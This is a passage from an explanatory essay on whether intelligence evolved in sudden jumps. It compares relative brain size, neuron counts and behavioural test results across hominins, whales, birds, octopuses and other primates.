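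Like humans, the aye-aye, the lemur family and the capuchin monkeys had upward shifts, while howler monkeys and the leaf-eating colobines shifted downwards. The outlier test needs some caution, because it identified one subspecies of chimpanzee as having an unusually large brain for its body and another as having an unusually small one. When a close relative is in the data, the prediction is so precise that a modest difference or a measurement error can look exceptional. But neither plausibly explains an excess of more than 200 per cent.

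### A curved relation and other fast branches

The encephalization quotient (EQ) assumes that brain mass plotted against body mass, both as logarithms, follows a straight line. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested this on 1,504 mammal species and found a curve:

log(brain) = a + b × log(body) − 0.019 × (log(body))²

The last term lowers the slope by about 0.04 for every tenfold increase in body mass, so brain size rises about 44 per cent less steeply with body size in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order (a large group such as the rodents or the primates).

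The difference between a straight line and a curve is considerable for big animals. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) reports a similar curve across 4,679 animal species, from insects to whales. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, which is slightly more than the roughly 7 kilograms the curve predicts but only two-thirds of the roughly 12 kilograms a straight line predicts. So a lineage that evolves very large bodies can seem to lose relative brain size, and one that shrinks from a great size can seem to gain it, only because the straight line is the wrong baseline.

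Venditti and colleagues used the curve as a baseline and estimated that relative brain size on the human branch evolved at 23 times the background rate for mammals. Expected change scales with the square root of the rate, so this is nearly five times the change expected on a branch of that length. The multiplier was 20.7 for Temminck's mouse, an African relative of the house mouse, on a branch of 9.5 million years. It was 16.4 for the branch leading to living elephants, which lasted 40 million years, and 9.3 for the bowhead whale. The mouse's result is a good reason not to treat rapid brain-size evolution on a branch as evidence of a leap in intelligence.

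Elephants are a more serious comparison because they would have changed about twice as much as humans, though over about six times as long. Multiplying rate by time makes their branch equivalent to about 660 million years at the background rate, compared with about 150 million for humans if our branch is 6.5 million years long. Typical change grows with the square root of this equivalent time. Fossils also support a large increase. *Moeritherium*, an elephant relative from about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.2, whereas living elephants are usually estimated at between 1 and 2.

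Venditti and colleagues found a long-term increase in relative brain size in only three orders: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. Brain mass rose on more than 80 per cent of primate branches, while body mass rose on fewer than 65 per cent. They think this trend began over 55 million years ago, long before hominins appeared. If so, hominins greatly accelerated an existing trend, and the first large-brained *Homo* did not follow a long standstill.

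### Toothed whales

Dolphins have EQs of about 4 to 5, higher than any primate's except humans'. Montgomery, Geisler and colleagues (2013) estimated that the last common ancestor of whales, dolphins and hippos had an EQ of 0.465, less than half the mammalian average. The archaeocetes, early whales that lived from about 53 to 30 million years ago, stayed close to that figure. But the common ancestor of all living whales and dolphins, about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of about 1.4, three times as high. EQ rose again 15 to 20 million years ago, at the origin of the group that includes dolphins, porpoises and belugas.

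Marino, McShea and Uhen (2004) also found two increases, using CT scans of fossil skulls, and reported that bodies became smaller during the earlier one. The smaller bodies inflate the tripling, because halving body mass raises EQ by 59 per cent even if brain size stays the same. The straight-line baseline may inflate it further.

The earlier increase could still qualify as a jump. EQ rose from 0.465 to a dolphin's 4.5 over 53 million years, doubling about every 16 million years. At that rate, EQ takes about 25 million years to triple. If the tripling took five million years, the jump would be about 20 million years, compared with one million for the best candidate among the hominins. If it took 18 million, the longest the dates above allow, the jump would be about seven million. These numbers are large mainly because whales' long-run rate is low. Even five million years would be 250,000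 generations at twenty years each, so the change would be abrupt only in geological terms.

### Crows and parrots

Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, combined brain volumes for more than 2,000 living birds with those of 22 extinct birds and 12 dinosaurs from the group that gave rise to birds. They looked for places on the evolutionary tree where the line relating brain size to body size changed its slope or height. They found no such change at the origin of flight. *Archaeopteryx*, an early bird, falls on the same line as its close dinosaur relatives, so flight apparently did not require an increase in relative brain size.

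Most of the increases came after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. For a 500-gram bird, the fitted lines give a brain of about 2.8 cc on the ancestral pattern, which pigeons still follow. The figure is 3.7 cc for many of the groups that branched off next, 5.6 for hawks and falcons, 6.0 for songbirds in general, 8.9 for the crow family and 9.2 for parrots. These figures assume that the lines use natural logarithms of milligrams and cubic millimetres, which gives realistic brain sizes for living birds. A crow's brain is about three times the ancestral size for its body weight, but the increase came in several steps, and the crow family's own step was about 50 per cent.

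Crows and parrots reached similar relative brain sizes in different ways. Parrots did so mainly by becoming smaller. Halving an ancestor's body mass without changing its brain size would account for the whole difference between parrots and ordinary songbirds. In the crow family, bodies and brains both grew, but brains grew faster. Ksepka and colleagues found that relative brain size evolved faster in this family than in any other birds. Jeroen Smaers, one of the researchers, called crows "the hominins of the bird kingdom" in *Researchers traces the history of brain evolution from tyrannosaurs to modern crows* (2020).

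The comparison fairly describes how crow brains evolved, but a single step of 50 per cent is far smaller than the hominin increase. Brain volume may understate the change in birds, though, because their brains have more neurons per gram than most mammals' brains do.

### Mammals after the dinosaurs

After the dinosaurs other than birds died out, mammals took over many of their ways of life. A broad comparative study by Smaers and colleagues (2021) inferred that relative brain size increased after the extinction, which would fit the idea that intelligence helped mammals do this. But the study included no skulls from the Paleocene, the ten million years immediately after the extinction.

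Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, CT-scanned 34 fossils, half from the Paleocene and half from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), and added data from earlier work. They found that mammals' brains grew during the Paleocene but their bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below its level in the age of dinosaurs. The result held when the researchers varied the family tree, the body mass estimates and the date at which placental mammals originated.

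In the Eocene, relative brain size then rose separately in several orders, including early primates, carnivores, rodents and hoofed mammals. Much of the growth was in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles higher cognition and combines information from the senses. Older groups with smaller brains also died out, which would have raised the average, as the loss of *Paranthropus* did among hominins.

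This is weak evidence for a jump, because the increase was spread over many lineages and up to 22 million years. It is much better evidence that the methods can go wrong without fossils from the right period, since a sophisticated analysis that lacked them got the direction of change wrong over a ten-million-year span. The estimates for elephants and mice could contain similar errors, because there are no fossils along their branches to correct them.

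The table sets these lineages beside the human one. The measures differ, so only very large differences between rows mean much.

| Lineage | Change in relative brain size | Time available | Brain or body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | to 3.4 times the volume expected for a primate | about 7 million years | both grew, brains much more |
| Elephants | EQ from 0.2 to between 1 and 2 | about 35 million years | both grew, brains more than expected |
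| Early whales to the ancestor of living whales | EQ from 0.5 to 1.4 | at most 18 million years | bodies shrank during the increase |
| Ancestor of living whales to dolphins | EQ from 1.4 to between 4 and 5 | about 35 million years | shares of brain and body uncertain |
| Crow family | 3.2 times the ancestral bird pattern | under 66 million years, in several steps | both grew, brains faster |
| Parrots | 3.3 times the ancestral bird pattern | under 66 million years, in several steps | mainly smaller bodies |
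| Placental mammals | a fall, then a rise in several orders | 10 million years, then 22 million | bodies grew faster, then brains |

Several lineages roughly tripled their relative brain size, so the amount of change in humans is not unique, but its speed is more unusual. Averaged over the periods in the table, relative brain size doubled about every four million years in humans, compared with about every 20 million from the ancestor of living whales to dolphins and nearly every 40 million in crows. This comparison favours humans, however, because measured rates of evolution fall as the interval gets longer, and the human period is the shortest.

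### Bursts and gradual evolution

Evolutionary biologists disagree about what such fast episodes mean. In *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022) argue that ordinary gradual evolution can explain them. They studied body size, not brain size, in 2,859 mammal species. Their model separates directional changes, which make a lineage larger or smaller, from changes in evolvability, which affect how much its descendants vary in size afterwards. Many earlier models combine the two, so they can explain a large change only by assuming that evolution became more variable.

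Pagel and colleagues found 417 directional changes, averaging about fivefold. In the largest increase, the ancestors of a group of baleen whales grew almost a hundredfold in 7.6 million years. The size of the changes was only weakly related to branch length and levelled off after about ten million years, whereas steady change should produce larger changes on longer branches. They therefore think the changes tended to come in bursts, possibly around the time new species formed. A set of fossil ancestors and descendants, separated by about a tenth as much time as the average branch, showed a similar pattern.

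Yet the researchers could explain the bursts as biased random walks. A walker who takes a million steps of equal size, with forwards and backwards equally likely, typically ends up about 1,000 steps from the start. If 51 per cent of the steps go forwards, the walker ends up about 20,000 steps ahead, which is twenty times as far with steps of the same size. The researchers found that new mutations would generally supply enough variation to account for the changes they had inferred over the same periods. Even the hundredfold growth of the baleen whales comes to about 0.001 per cent per generation, assuming a generation of 20 years.

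This shows that ordinary steps can produce large changes, at least in body size, but it doesn't rule out that a few of the steps were bigger. The comparison also covers the branch's whole duration. If all the change happened within one per cent of that time, far fewer new mutations would have been available, although selection could also draw on variation already in the population.

In *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* (2025), Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues divided the change on each branch of the evolutionary tree into a gradual part, which grows with time, and a spike at the fork where the branch begins. They also estimated how many forks are missing because one of the two descendant lineages died out or left no data, and allowed a spike for each.

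The researchers analysed 153 physical traits in 27 living and 52 fossil cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squids, and attributed 99 per cent of the change to the branching of lineages. Gradual evolution would have altered fewer than two of the traits in 500 million years, whereas each branching event altered an average of about seven.

The traits studied in octopuses and their relatives were physical ones, such as shell shape, tentacle structure and the number of fins, rather than measures of intelligence. Each trait was divided into separate categories, so slow change within a category would not register. Douglas and colleagues also point out that related traits, such as the presence of a shell and its shape, may change together, and they consider one of the largest spikes in their tree a false positive. Across 11 sets of DNA data, the model with spikes performed better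 in five and worse in three, and the rest were inconclusive. Change seems to be linked to branching in some groups but not in others.

Even where rapid change does coincide with branching, the branching may not have caused it. Budd and Mann (2025), in *Evolutionary Tempo, Supertaxa, and Living Fossils*, propose a model in which a single varying "tempo" sets both how fast a lineage evolves and how readily it splits. Fast lineages would leave the most descendants, so most living species would have unusually fast-evolving ancestors, and large living groups would tend to show explosive early evolution. If the model is right, we should expect to find a burst at the origins of successful groups such as songbirds or placental mammals, whether or not anything special happened then.

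Pagel and colleagues disagree with Douglas and colleagues less than the words "gradual" and "abrupt" suggest, since a burst of change at a branching point can consist of ordinary small steps. They still disagree about how often change clusters at branching points. For brains, the most direct evidence is the hominin study by Püschel and colleagues, who found no such clustering.

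## Neuron counts and brain structure

A gram of a capuchin monkey's brain holds more than three times as many neurons as a gram of a capybara's, a difference that comparisons of brain size miss. A lineage could therefore gain many neurons while its brain barely grew, and its braincases would show no sign of the jump.

### Counting nuclei

Neuroscientists used to estimate the number of neurons in a brain region by counting those in small tissue samples under a microscope and scaling up. In Scientific American, Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls that this worked properly only in well-defined, uniform regions and would have taken far too long for a whole brain. She and Roberto Lent published a quicker method in 2005, the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a uniform liquid. It relies on each brain cell having exactly one nucleus.

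Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, describe how they count the neurons in a brain. They harden the brain with a fixative, cut it into its main parts and weigh them. They grind each part in a detergent solution until only loose nuclei remain, stain the DNA so that the nuclei glow, and top up the liquid to a known volume. While shaking the liquid to keep the nuclei evenly spread, they take at least four 10-microlitre samples and count the nuclei. If a sample from 10 millilitres of liquid has 50,000 nuclei, the tissue had 50 million cells. They then add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and check at least 500 nuclei. If 40 per cent have the protein, the tissue had 20 million neurons.

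### A scaled-up primate brain

With such counts, Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, could describe how brain mass grows with the number of neurons, *N*:

rodents: brain mass ∝ N^1.55

primates: brain mass ∝ N^1.06

Ten times as many neurons makes a rodent's brain 35 times as heavy but a primate's only 11 times as heavy, because rodents' neurons get larger as their number increases and primates' don't. The capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in 52 grams. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms, nearly four times as heavy as a blue whale's.

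Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) used the method on adult male human brains. The table compares their averages with the predictions for a 1.5-kilogram brain. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, and the cerebellum, at the back, helps coordinate movement.

| Neurons (billions) | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
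| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human brain has only about 7 per cent fewer neurons than the primate scaling rule predicts, so Herculano-Houzel calls it a scaled-up primate brain. The total is this close partly because two larger differences nearly cancel out: the cortex has nine billion fewer neurons than predicted, and the cerebellum has eight billion more. Part of the cortical shortfall arises because the rule also predicts a heavier cortex, but even for a cortex of the actual weight, it predicts about 22 billion neurons.

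Human neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024) compares several studies in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and argues that the human total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100 per cent or more. We can be fairly confident that humans have far more neurons than a rodent-style brain of the same size would, but not that they match the primate rule to within a few per cent.

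The large-scale arrangement of neurons in the human brain doesn't look exceptional either. Research covered in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) found no relative increase in neurons in the human prefrontal region, the front of the cortex, which is often credited with planning and reasoning. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum is also as expected for a primate, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it isn't the highest among primates. These counts cover large regions, so they could miss important changes in smaller ones.

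If neuron density in our ancestors' brains followed the same pattern as in other primates, their neuron numbers rose roughly in proportion to brain volume, without a separate jump in density that fossil braincases couldn't show. This scaling doesn't explain why the brain became so large. Herculano-Houzel suggests that human brains are not too big for human bodies and that great apes, especially gorillas, have unusually big bodies. That may be part of the explanation, but the human brain was still exceptionally large in Miller and colleagues' comparison, where great apes were a small minority.

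### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but only the human figure comes from a count of the whole brain. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives 28 billion for chimpanzees, a figure predicted from brain mass using the primate rule, so the ratio mostly reflects the difference in brain mass. With Goriely's range for humans, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.5.

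Humans probably have two to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. According to the chapter, the cortex holds 20 to 25 per cent of all brain neurons in most mammals studied. If chimpanzees fit that pattern, they have 5.6 to 7 billion cortical neurons, and the human count of 16 billion is 2.3 to 2.9 times as many. The other human averages would widen the range to 1.5 to 3.8 times. Counting the neurons directly in chimpanzees is laborious because neuron density varies across the cortex. For *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) sampled 742 places in half of one animal's cortex.

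The chapter also estimates neuron numbers for extinct hominins: 27 to 35 billion for *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for *H. heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals. These estimates are braincase volumes converted with the primate rule, so they can't reveal a jump that isn't already visible in the volumes. They imply a rise of about 40 per cent from *H. erectus* to living humans, although the chapter elsewhere describes this rise as a near doubling.

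Neurons use a lot of energy, which makes a very abrupt increase in their number less plausible. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 516 for a human brain. An ape whose neurons suddenly doubled from 28 to 56 billion would need another 168 kilocalories a day. She thinks living great apes could not easily find that much extra food, and that cooking removed the limit for our ancestors by making food quicker to eat and increasing the energy they got from it. If so, brains might have grown quickly once people cooked, but the change in diet would have had to come first or at the same time.

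A threefold increase in neurons could still have produced a much larger increase in ability. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, which have about three times as many as baboons. Because neurons work in combination, she expects ability to rise exponentially with their number, perhaps with thresholds. She says the result "may look like 'jumps'" in intelligence.

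Nobody has measured such a curve, and the anatomy gives it only limited support. The few available studies suggest that the density of synapses, the connections between neurons, is about the same across species, so a brain three times as large would have about three times as many connections. In larger primate brains, a smaller share of cortical neurons send fibres to distant regions. The number of possible activity patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but this is true of any brain, including those of animals much less capable than humans.

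### Small brains with many neurons

The number of neurons in a brain depends on their density as well as the brain's size. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2019) gives examples. One blue-and-yellow macaw had 3.1 billion neurons in a 21-gram brain, about as many as a squirrel monkey has in 30 grams. A grey parrot has about 1.6 billion in 9 grams, while an owl monkey has 1.5 billion in 16 grams. A rook, a member of the crow family, also has about 1.5 billion.

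Crows and parrots also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the bird forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that the ratio of neurons in the pallium to neurons in the cerebellum is 1.6 in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals. A parrot can therefore have as many forebrain neurons as a monkey with a much larger brain.

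These comparisons are between animals whose lineages separated more than 300 million years ago. To find out when neuron numbers rose, Kverková and colleagues counted neurons in 107 reptile species and 37 bird species and added earlier counts, for a total of 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 83 million neurons in its brain, half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs less than 5 grams.

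Birds have brains about six times as large as those of reptiles of the same body mass, and mammals about eight times, but both have about 20 times as many neurons. Most of the additional neurons are in the cerebellum, where birds have 45 times and mammals 69 times as many as reptiles. In the forebrain, which biologists usually associate with flexible problem-solving, birds have only 17 times and mammals 9 times as many. There is growing evidence, though, that the cerebellum also contributes to cognition.

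### Four shifts in 300 million years

Kverková and colleagues then looked for where on the family tree the relation between brain mass and neuron number changed. They found major increases in neuron number relative to brain mass on only four branches, those leading to mammals, birds, anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes), and core land birds, a group that includes hawks, owls, falcons, songbirds and parrots. No reptile group had a major shift. After these increases, anthropoids and core land birds had similar neuron numbers for their brain mass, even though their brains are organised very differently.

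Four shifts in over 300 million years might sound like a history of rare leaps. Whether they were leaps depends on how long the branches are, which the paper does not list. The usual rough dates for the forks give an idea:

| Branch leading to | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Mammals | over 100 million years |
| Birds | about 150 million years |
| Anthropoid primates | 20 to 30 million years |
| Core land birds | perhaps a few million years |

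A twentyfold rise in neuron number for body size is a little more than four doublings. If the rise took 120 million years in mammals, each doubling took about 28 million years on average. In birds, each would have taken about 34 million. Gingerich estimates that hominin brain volume doubled about every 1.7 million years. Most of the increase in mammals or birds might have happened in a much shorter time, but the animals whose neuron counts could show this, the early relatives of mammals and the dinosaurs closest to birds, are extinct.

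The core land birds are the best candidate for a jump, because the main groups of living birds separated in quick succession around the time of the mass extinction 66 million years ago. But even a branch of only two million years would cover about half a million generations at four years each. As with Miller and colleagues' shifts, the actual change may also lag behind the shift in the statistical model, so neuron density could have continued to rise long after the branch ended.

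The model also assigns a single relation to the whole tree before the first shifts, so there is no earlier rate to compare these changes with. The researchers consider their sample far from complete, so more data might show that the shifts happened in smaller steps. However, they reported shifts only in groups of more than three species, so the analysis could not have detected a change in humans alone.

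One proposed explanation for the higher neuron counts of birds and mammals doesn't require a sudden improvement in brain design. Birds and mammals are warm-blooded and use a lot of energy even at rest, so additional neurons raise their total energy use by a smaller percentage than they would a reptile's. Warm-bloodedness may therefore have loosened a limit on neuron numbers. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its body temperature, has a neuron density in its forebrain similar to a reptile's. This fits the explanation, though a single species can't establish the cause.

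### Octopuses and other molluscs

The widest gap between an intelligent lineage and its relatives may be among the molluscs, which include cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and others) as well as snails and mussels. According to *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain*, the central nervous system of an adult octopus has more than 30 distinct lobes and about 200 million cells, comparable to the number of neurons in a treeshrew's brain. *Aplysia*, a sea slug that neuroscientists often study, has about 20,000 neurons by the usual textbook figure. The octopus figure is about 10,000 times larger, although it includes cells that are not neurons.

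Octopuses and their relatives also behave more flexibly than most other molluscs. They solve problems and use tools, and parts of the octopus brain store long-term memories. *Aplysia* can learn too, but mostly in simple ways, such as responding less to a repeated harmless touch.

The genetic changes that accompanied the larger brains include new microRNAs, short molecules that regulate how much protein a cell makes from particular genes. Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues (2022) connect microRNAs with the origin of the octopus brain in *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain*. Octopuses and their relatives gained many new microRNAs, much as vertebrates did, and *miRNA regulation in brain tissue space* notes that the new ones are especially common in nervous tissue.

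The octopus genome is also about 70 per cent larger than a mussel's. *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* attributes this to the growth of a few gene families rather than simple duplication. One of these families, the protocadherins, helps build and maintain the vertebrate nervous system. *Emergence of novel cephalopod gene regulation and expression through large-scale genome reorganization* identifies hundreds of new clusters of neighbouring genes in a squid, some of which are particularly active in the nervous system.

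The variety of these changes makes a single decisive mutation seem unlikely, but it doesn't show how quickly the brain grew, or which changes caused the growth and which accompanied it. Many of the changes could have come after the first large brains and refined them.

Even a 10,000-fold difference in neuron count does not require fast evolution. It is about 13 doublings, and cephalopods have existed for roughly 500 million years. If their ancestors had about as many neurons as the sea slug *Aplysia*, one doubling every 38 million years would have been enough. The increase could have been far more sudden, but cephalopods have no bony skull to preserve the brain's shape in fossils. The nautilus, a cephalopod with a shell, has a simpler brain, but both it and *Aplysia* are living cousins of other cephalopods, not their ancestors. The ancestors of *Aplysia* may also have had more neurons than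 it does.

### Do more neurons mean more intelligence?

Neuron counts matter here only if they are a good measure of intelligence, and elephants show that the total count is not. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The number of neurons in the cortex is therefore a better measure than the total, at least when comparing elephants with humans.

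The elephant count also showed that predictions from scaling rules can be wrong. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel thought it reasonable to expect elephants to follow a rule close to the one for rodents, which gives 23 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the actual number. In a later chapter, she predicted that humans would prove to have more neurons than any other animal. The prediction for chimpanzees is better supported, because cell counts from the cerebellum of orangutans and a gorilla correctly predicted the size of their cerebellum and cortex.

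Neuron counts have the same problem as brain size, because bigger animals tend to have more neurons. Body mass explains 78 to 82 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and about 90 per cent among primates, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. There are still large exceptions. Gorillas, for example, are at least as heavy as humans but are predicted to have only 33 billion neurons.

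Comparisons between birds and mammals are harder, because the same number of neurons might do more in one type of brain than in the other. Most of the mammalian cortex has six layers, whereas the neurons in a bird's pallium form clusters. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, whose long fibres connect distant regions, and so need more neurons for the same computation, but AI Impacts describes pyramidal cells as common in the bird pallium. Among birds, at least, the number of pallial neurons does seem to matter, since species with more of them showed more innovative behaviour in a survey by Sol and colleagues, cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*.

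AI Impacts tried to compare the two designs directly. Tegan McCaslin, who ran the study, chose two pairs of animals with matching neuron counts, the owl monkey with the grey parrot and the squirrel monkey with the macaw. The second pair had about twice as many neurons as the first. She collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, removed clues to which were birds where possible, and asked people to rate how cognitively complex the behaviour was. After a pilot, 104 online workers completed the final survey, and she analysed the 77 who had understood the instructions. (AI Impacts gives the total as 83, which matches these 77 plus a panel of six people from the pilot.)

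On balance, participants rated the animals with more neurons higher and did not consistently favour birds or primates. This is some evidence that a neuron contributes about as much in a parrot as in a monkey. But the result depends heavily on tool use, the category participants considered most informative. In that category, the squirrel monkey and the macaw scored almost the same, and each scored more than three and a half points above the animals with fewer neurons (the pilot had used a ten-point scale). The other categories did not show this pattern. Primates scored higher on navigation and shelter, where the owl monkey even outscored the macaw. Birds scored slightly higher on social behaviour, and there were no clear differences in care of young.

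The tool-use scores are also uncertain. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and took this to mean that they don't, although grey parrots do use tools in captivity. Much of the evidence on grey parrots came from a single author. The raters were not experts on animal behaviour, and nobody had checked whether ratings of this kind agree with tests of the same animals. With only four kinds of animal, a few overlooked observations could change the ranking.

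## Behavioural tests across species

For more than a century, psychologists have tested how animals solve problems. They still disagree about what kind of difference the tests show between humans and other animals, and whether the tests show any real differences among nonhuman species.

### Degree or kind

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though very great, is one of degree and not of kind. He thought other animals had simpler versions of human memory, curiosity and reason.

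In *Darwin's Mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that many animals notice similarities between things they perceive, such as two circles, but argue that only humans also compare the roles that things play. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although the objects look nothing alike. They think that much of what is distinctive about human thought depends on this ability, including language and reasoning about unobservable causes.

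The biologist Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, lists tool use, abstract signals, memory of particular events and awareness of one's own knowledge among the skills once proposed as unique to humans. Researchers have since reported each of them in some other species. They have even reported that arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, can reason by analogy, which is close to the ability that Penn and colleagues reserve for humans. But a simple version of a skill may be far from the human version. Dornhaus considers human abstract thought and language unmatched, and suggests that more of the same brain cells and connections could produce results that differ in kind.

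Knowing whether species' reasoning differs in degree or in kind would not settle whether there was a jump in intelligence. A difference in degree can arise within a few thousand generations, while a new kind of reasoning can start out weak and improve over a million years. The first appearance of such reasoning would be an increase from zero, which AI Impacts excludes from its count of discontinuities.

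### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that nonhuman vertebrates don't differ in intelligence, either in degree or in kind. He called this the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence refutes it. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarises his view that humans differ from other animals because only humans have a language device. If he was right, vertebrate intelligence stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years and then rose only in the human lineage.

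Macphail's case rests on contextual variables. One species may outscore another because it is hungrier, sees the test objects better or finds the apparatus easier to handle. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had raised this possibility in 1965, when fish did badly on reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded choices are swapped.

Pigeons provide the best-documented example. In a matching test, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and must then choose the circle over a vertical line. To find out whether it has learned the general idea of matching, researchers switch to objects it has never seen. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe infant chimpanzees that took 816 trials to reach about 85 per cent correct, then stayed at that level through their first 24 trials with new objects. Most early experiments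 found little or no sign that pigeons could apply what they had learned to new objects.

Researchers eventually found that two changes to the procedure mattered. They made the pigeon peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which probably encouraged it to treat the sample as separate from the choices. They also trained with three objects instead of two. With two objects, a pigeon can memorise the right response to each of the four possible arrangements of sample and choices, but three objects allow twelve arrangements. With both changes, pigeons transferred to a new colour and a new shape as well as monkeys did. Like the monkeys, they failed when both new objects were shapes.

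Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in kind, and that the main difference in degree is how far researchers have to adapt a test before a species passes it. This is a bigger concession to Macphail's critics than it may seem, because needing less help to find a general rule is a reasonable part of what people mean by intelligence. Monkeys grasped the idea with one response to the sample and two training objects. Some differences between species have also held up so far. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a finding that monkeys, but not pigeons, learn categories faster when the rule depends on a single feature, so that ignoring the others helps.

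Apes can also fail because of the procedure. In the trap-tube test, an animal uses a tool to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Bastos and Taylor (2020) report in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* that apes learned much faster once they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. The apes also began to pass the control test, in which the experimenter turns the tube upside down so that the trap no longer matters.

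Bastos and Taylor nevertheless reject Macphail's hypothesis. They argue that if unsuitable procedures caused the failures, results should differ more between distant relatives than between close ones, because distant relatives differ more in their senses and habits. Yet great apes, crows and parrots pass some tests that their closer relatives fail. In one of these tests, an experimenter puts food in a container, moves the container behind several screens, and then shows that it is empty. The animal has to infer that the food is behind one of the screens. Great apes, crows and parrots succeed. Several other mammals fail, although they can follow food that stays in view as it moves between the screens, so they evidently see it and want it.

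The argument is good but not conclusive. Great apes, crows and parrots might share something besides intelligence that helps with these tests, such as a habit of digging out hidden food. Researchers may also have tried more versions of each test with animals they expected to do well. Zentall accepts in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* that it may be impossible to prove Macphail wrong, since nobody can be sure that every condition suited every species. Any single failure has an alternative explanation, but a species that does better across many unrelated tests is harder to explain away, because each test would need a different explanation.

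### Large comparisons of primates

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, looked for such a pattern in published experiments on 24 genera of non-human primates. The experiments covered nine types of problem and 30 specific procedures. In one procedure, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to slide food off a bent wire, and the chimpanzees did better on all 40 wire shapes. The researchers combined studies only when the procedures were nearly identical, and left out infants, animals raised in isolation and animals that didn't try. They ranked the genera within each procedure and used a statistical model to test whether some genera ranked high across all types of problem or only on particular ones.

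No genus was especially good at a particular type of problem, but genera differed in overall performance, and great apes did significantly better than the other groups. This is fairly strong evidence against Macphail's hypothesis, at least within primates. But the researchers used only types of problem on which somebody had already found a difference between species, so the result doesn't show how often primates perform alike. Rankings also don't show how far apart the genera are, so nobody can use them to calculate the size of a jump.

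Deaner and other colleagues then compared overall performance with brain size. According to *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a news report on the study, a species' overall brain size predicted performance better than measures corrected for body size. If that also held for extinct species, an increase in relative brain size that came from shrinking bodies, as in parrots, would mean little for intelligence, and the braincase volumes of hominins would be a better guide to it than their encephalization quotients. Deaner was more cautious in a report by Grand Valley State University, saying that the study had too few species to settle the matter and that some correction for body size is probably necessary. Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, and he found it hard to imagine that they are smarter.

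Laboratory tests cover few species and may not suit all of them. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) therefore draws on reports of what primates do on their own initiative. The researchers searched more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years and counted reports of four kinds of behaviour: inventing new solutions, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden food. They added published counts of a fifth, deceiving other animals. Well-studied species have more reports, so the researchers adjusted each count for the number of articles about the species.

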